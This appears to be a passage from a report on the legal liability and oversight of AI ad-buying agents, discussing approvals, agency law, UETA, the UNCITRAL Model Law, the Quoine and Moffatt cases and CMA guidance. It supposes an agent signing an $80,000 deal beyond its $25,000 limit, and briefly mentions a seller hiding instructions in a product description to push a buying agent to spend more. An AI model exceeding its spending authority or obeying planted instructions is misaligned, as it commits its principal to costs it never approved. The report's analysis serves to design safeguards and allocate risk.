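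None of these experiments involved media buyers. An experienced buyer may recognise a strange CPM more easily than a developer recognises a dangerous command, but the results are still a good reason to measure how well reviewers perform before relying on them.

### What makes an approval real

Approval has to come before the commitment, because stopping the ads later may not release the advertiser from a guaranteed deal. The booking system should not send an acceptance or start a campaign until it has a record of the approval.

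The reviewer also needs to see the actual terms and audience rather than the agent's description of them. For a deal, this includes the cancellation terms and any framework agreement the purchase would bypass. For an audience, it includes figures on people's finances.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes anchoring bias, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own opinion. A reviewer could write down a fair price for the ad space before opening the agent's recommendation. This takes a minute and provides an independent figure to compare with the offer.

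The same paper notes that users have to pursue their own goals with an agent while supervising it. A campaign manager who is behind on a sales target has a reason to approve a doubtful deal, so someone in procurement or finance may be better placed to approve large ones.

A material change should require fresh approval, for example if the agent builds a new audience or the publisher lengthens the commitment or replaces the sites on the list. But if every trivial change triggers a request, reviewers will soon stop reading the requests. They could instead approve a range, such as any cancellable purchase from one publisher at a CPM of up to $12, and review anything outside it separately.

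A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing bad deals in with the real ones and blocking the planted deals from reaching sellers. If the reviewers approve 12 of 20 planted deals, the company learns, without losing any money, that it needs a different process.

### When an agent's deal binds the advertiser

If these controls fail and the agent signs a deal outside its mandate, the advertiser may still have to pay. Agency law developed around human agents. A media buyer has actual authority to make the deals their employer has told them to make, plus whatever those instructions reasonably imply. Apparent authority comes from what the employer's conduct leads outsiders to believe the buyer may do.

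Suppose a company appoints a media director and pays for every deal they sign. A publisher can reasonably assume that the director has authority to sign another. Because of this apparent authority, a deal above $25,000 will usually bind the company even if it has privately told the director to stay below that amount, although the company may have a claim against the director. A publisher that knew about the limit couldn't rely on apparent authority.

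A buying agent isn't a legal person, so it can't hold authority in quite the way a person or company can. A court could instead treat it as a tool and its messages as the advertiser's own.

In the United States, section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machines. Forty-nine of the 50 states have adopted the Act, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. New York is the exception, as Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains, and a federal law on electronic signatures also applies.

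The Act's drafters anticipated that software might learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and they expected courts to adapt. Section 14 settles only whether a contract can exist without human review, and ordinary contract law still determines its terms. The Act gives individuals a limited right to undo their own errors when they deal with another party's electronic agent. If the agent makes the error, the general law of mistake usually applies.

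Other countries can copy rules from the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has legal force only where a country enacts it.

Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, and an unexpected result alone doesn't change this. A court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The article leaves the law of agency in place, so an advertising agency that uses a buying agent on a client's behalf might bind the client.

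Under Article 8, which is optional, the seller can't rely on an action if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it.

### What Quoine and Moffatt decided

The leading case on contracts between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also traded on it, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which then lost access to those prices.

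B2C2, a trading company, had programmed its software to default to a price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, if there were too few orders on the exchange, Quoine, to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. When Quoine automatically closed two other traders' positions, B2C2's software sold them about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day.

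The court held that Quoine had no right to cancel the contracts. The traders had agreed to let their algorithms make contracts and had chosen not to bargain for a right to review the results. To decide whether B2C2 had exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what its programmer knew or should have known, from the time of programming until the contracts were made. They found no knowledge that would justify setting the contracts aside.

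One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, an article in the Singapore Law Review, Mance would have let a court set a contract aside if the problem would have been obvious to a reasonable person. That rule would better protect an advertiser whose agent agreed to an absurd price.

The majority's reasoning concerned deterministic programs. Language models often aren't deterministic, and a programmer's knowledge doesn't reliably predict what a model will agree to in a particular negotiation. The court also didn't have to decide what happens when an agent exceeds its authority, because both programs had worked within their settings. An advertiser could argue that it had agreed to accept only what its agent did within the agent's limits, but a seller would reply that it had never seen those limits.

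The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a much smaller case from British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline didn't allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

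In the Air Canada chatbot case, the tribunal found that the airline had negligently given a customer false information. People often cite the case as proof that companies are bound by whatever their AI agents agree to, but the tribunal didn't consider whether a chatbot has authority to make contracts, and small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts. The case may be more useful to advertisers as buyers, when a seller's agent gives them false information. Blaming the software probably wouldn't protect a publisher whose seller agent exaggerated an audience, but a contract between businesses might exclude liability for such statements. The buying agent should therefore get the audience figures into the contract.

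### An $80,000 deal above a secret limit

Suppose an advertiser allows its agent to book deals of up to $25,000, and the agent signs a non-cancellable one for $80,000. The price is normal, the agent uses the advertiser's real credentials, and the publisher has no way to know about the limit.

The advertiser would probably have to pay for the deal. The agent had no actual authority to make it, but the advertiser had presented the agent to the publisher as able to buy. Under Section 14, the advertiser couldn't avoid the contract by arguing that no person reviewed it. The Model Law would attribute the purchase to the advertiser, and Article 8 wouldn't provide a defense because the publisher had no reason to suspect anything. A claim of mistake would fail for much the same reason. This prediction rests on general principles because none of these authorities deals with a language model that exceeded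 a private spending limit.

The advertiser has a stronger case if the publisher knew about the limit. With AdCP, a seller that received a signed approval for $25,000 and booked $80,000 would struggle to argue that it acted reasonably. So would a seller that hid instructions in its product description to make the agent spend more. The advertiser should object as soon as it discovers the deal, because letting the ads run could count as accepting it.

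Telling sellers about an agent's limits can, but need not, weaken its negotiating position. For example, an advertiser can announce that its agent may not make non-cancellable commitments without a named person's signature. This doesn't reveal the advertiser's budget or reservation price, and a publisher that has received the notice can't easily claim it thought the agent had authority to make such commitments alone.

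When an agency operates the buying agent, liability for payment also depends on whose name is on the contract. If the agency buys in its own name, the publisher can demand payment from it, and the agency then has to recover the money from its client. If the client's contract allows it to refuse unapproved purchases, the agency may have to cover the cost itself.

### Settling the question in advance

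Advertisers and publishers can agree on their own rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer clauses for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft from May 2026 that the European Law Institute hasn't adopted. Under the draft's basic rule, a company bears the legal effects of what its automated system does. Most of the draft's options excuse the company from an "unexpected outcome", and how the contract defines that term could determine who pays the $80,000.

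| What counts as unexpected | Would the $80,000 deal count? |
|---|---|
| An action outside the limits in the parties' contract | Only if the contract contains the $25,000 limit |
| An action the parties couldn't reasonably have expected | Probably not, if deals of this size are common |
| A deviation from the settings the user chose in accordance with the contract | Possibly, even if the publisher never saw the limit |

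The last definition favours the advertiser, because publishers could bear the risk of a setting they couldn't check. A careful publisher would probably insist on putting the limit in the contract. That would also be fairer, since both sides could then program their systems to enforce it.

In one version of the draft, the advertiser remains bound unless it gives prompt notice that it rejects the deal. An advertiser that chose this version would need a person or software to compare new bookings with the agent's limits every day. If it reconciled bookings only monthly, it might discover the $80,000 deal too late to reject it.

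### Who answers to consumers

Suppose an agency runs a retailer's campaign with a technology company's buying agent, and the agent promotes a sofa offer that hides an unavoidable charge. The three companies can divide the cost of the mistake by contract. The retailer might promise that its product information is accurate, the agency that it will supervise the campaign, and the technology company that its software works as described. Each may also give an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, and will usually want to cap the amount.

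A contract's liability caps can matter more than its promises. If the technology company limits its liability to a year's fees of $60,000 and the retailer has to refund customers $500,000, the retailer and the agency are left to dispute who bears at least $440,000 of the loss.

It may also be hard to tell who caused the problem. Loeb & Loeb's *When the Ad Writes Itself* (2025) explains that an agent works out for itself which tasks a goal requires and collaborates with other agents across several applications. The contracts should therefore require all three companies to keep logs and share them after an incident. Agencies also have to decide which of their own staff are responsible, and Digiday's *Who owns agentic workflows?* reports that many haven't.

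The contracts don't remove a regulator's claim, because the regulator didn't sign them and the duty to treat consumers fairly comes from legislation. An indemnity may let the retailer recover money later, but the retailer still has to answer to the regulator, even if the technology company has gone bankrupt. Similarly, under Article 10 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a company can't escape the consequences of breaking a rule just because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise.

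In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The CMA's direct enforcement powers also cover conduct by AI agents, according to HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026). The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, so a retailer with a turnover of £50 million could be fined up to £5 million and might also have to compensate consumers. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but the legislation behind it is.

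One of the CMA's examples is an agent that runs a marketing campaign. The business should make sure that prices include all unavoidable charges, that discounts are genuine and that paid endorsements are labelled. Someone with appropriate experience should review the campaign regularly, and if the business finds a problem, it should quickly correct the agent's prompts or workflows. The CMA considers speed especially important when an agent reaches many people or vulnerable customers.

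This example concerns the content of ads more than their audience. A reviewer who followed it literally could approve every word of a sofa offer without noticing that most of the people who saw it were in debt. But the CMA expects businesses to consider how an agent might affect customers indirectly, and to have a person "actively checking" its decisions. A log in which someone approved 97% of an agent's requests within seconds would be poor evidence of active checking.
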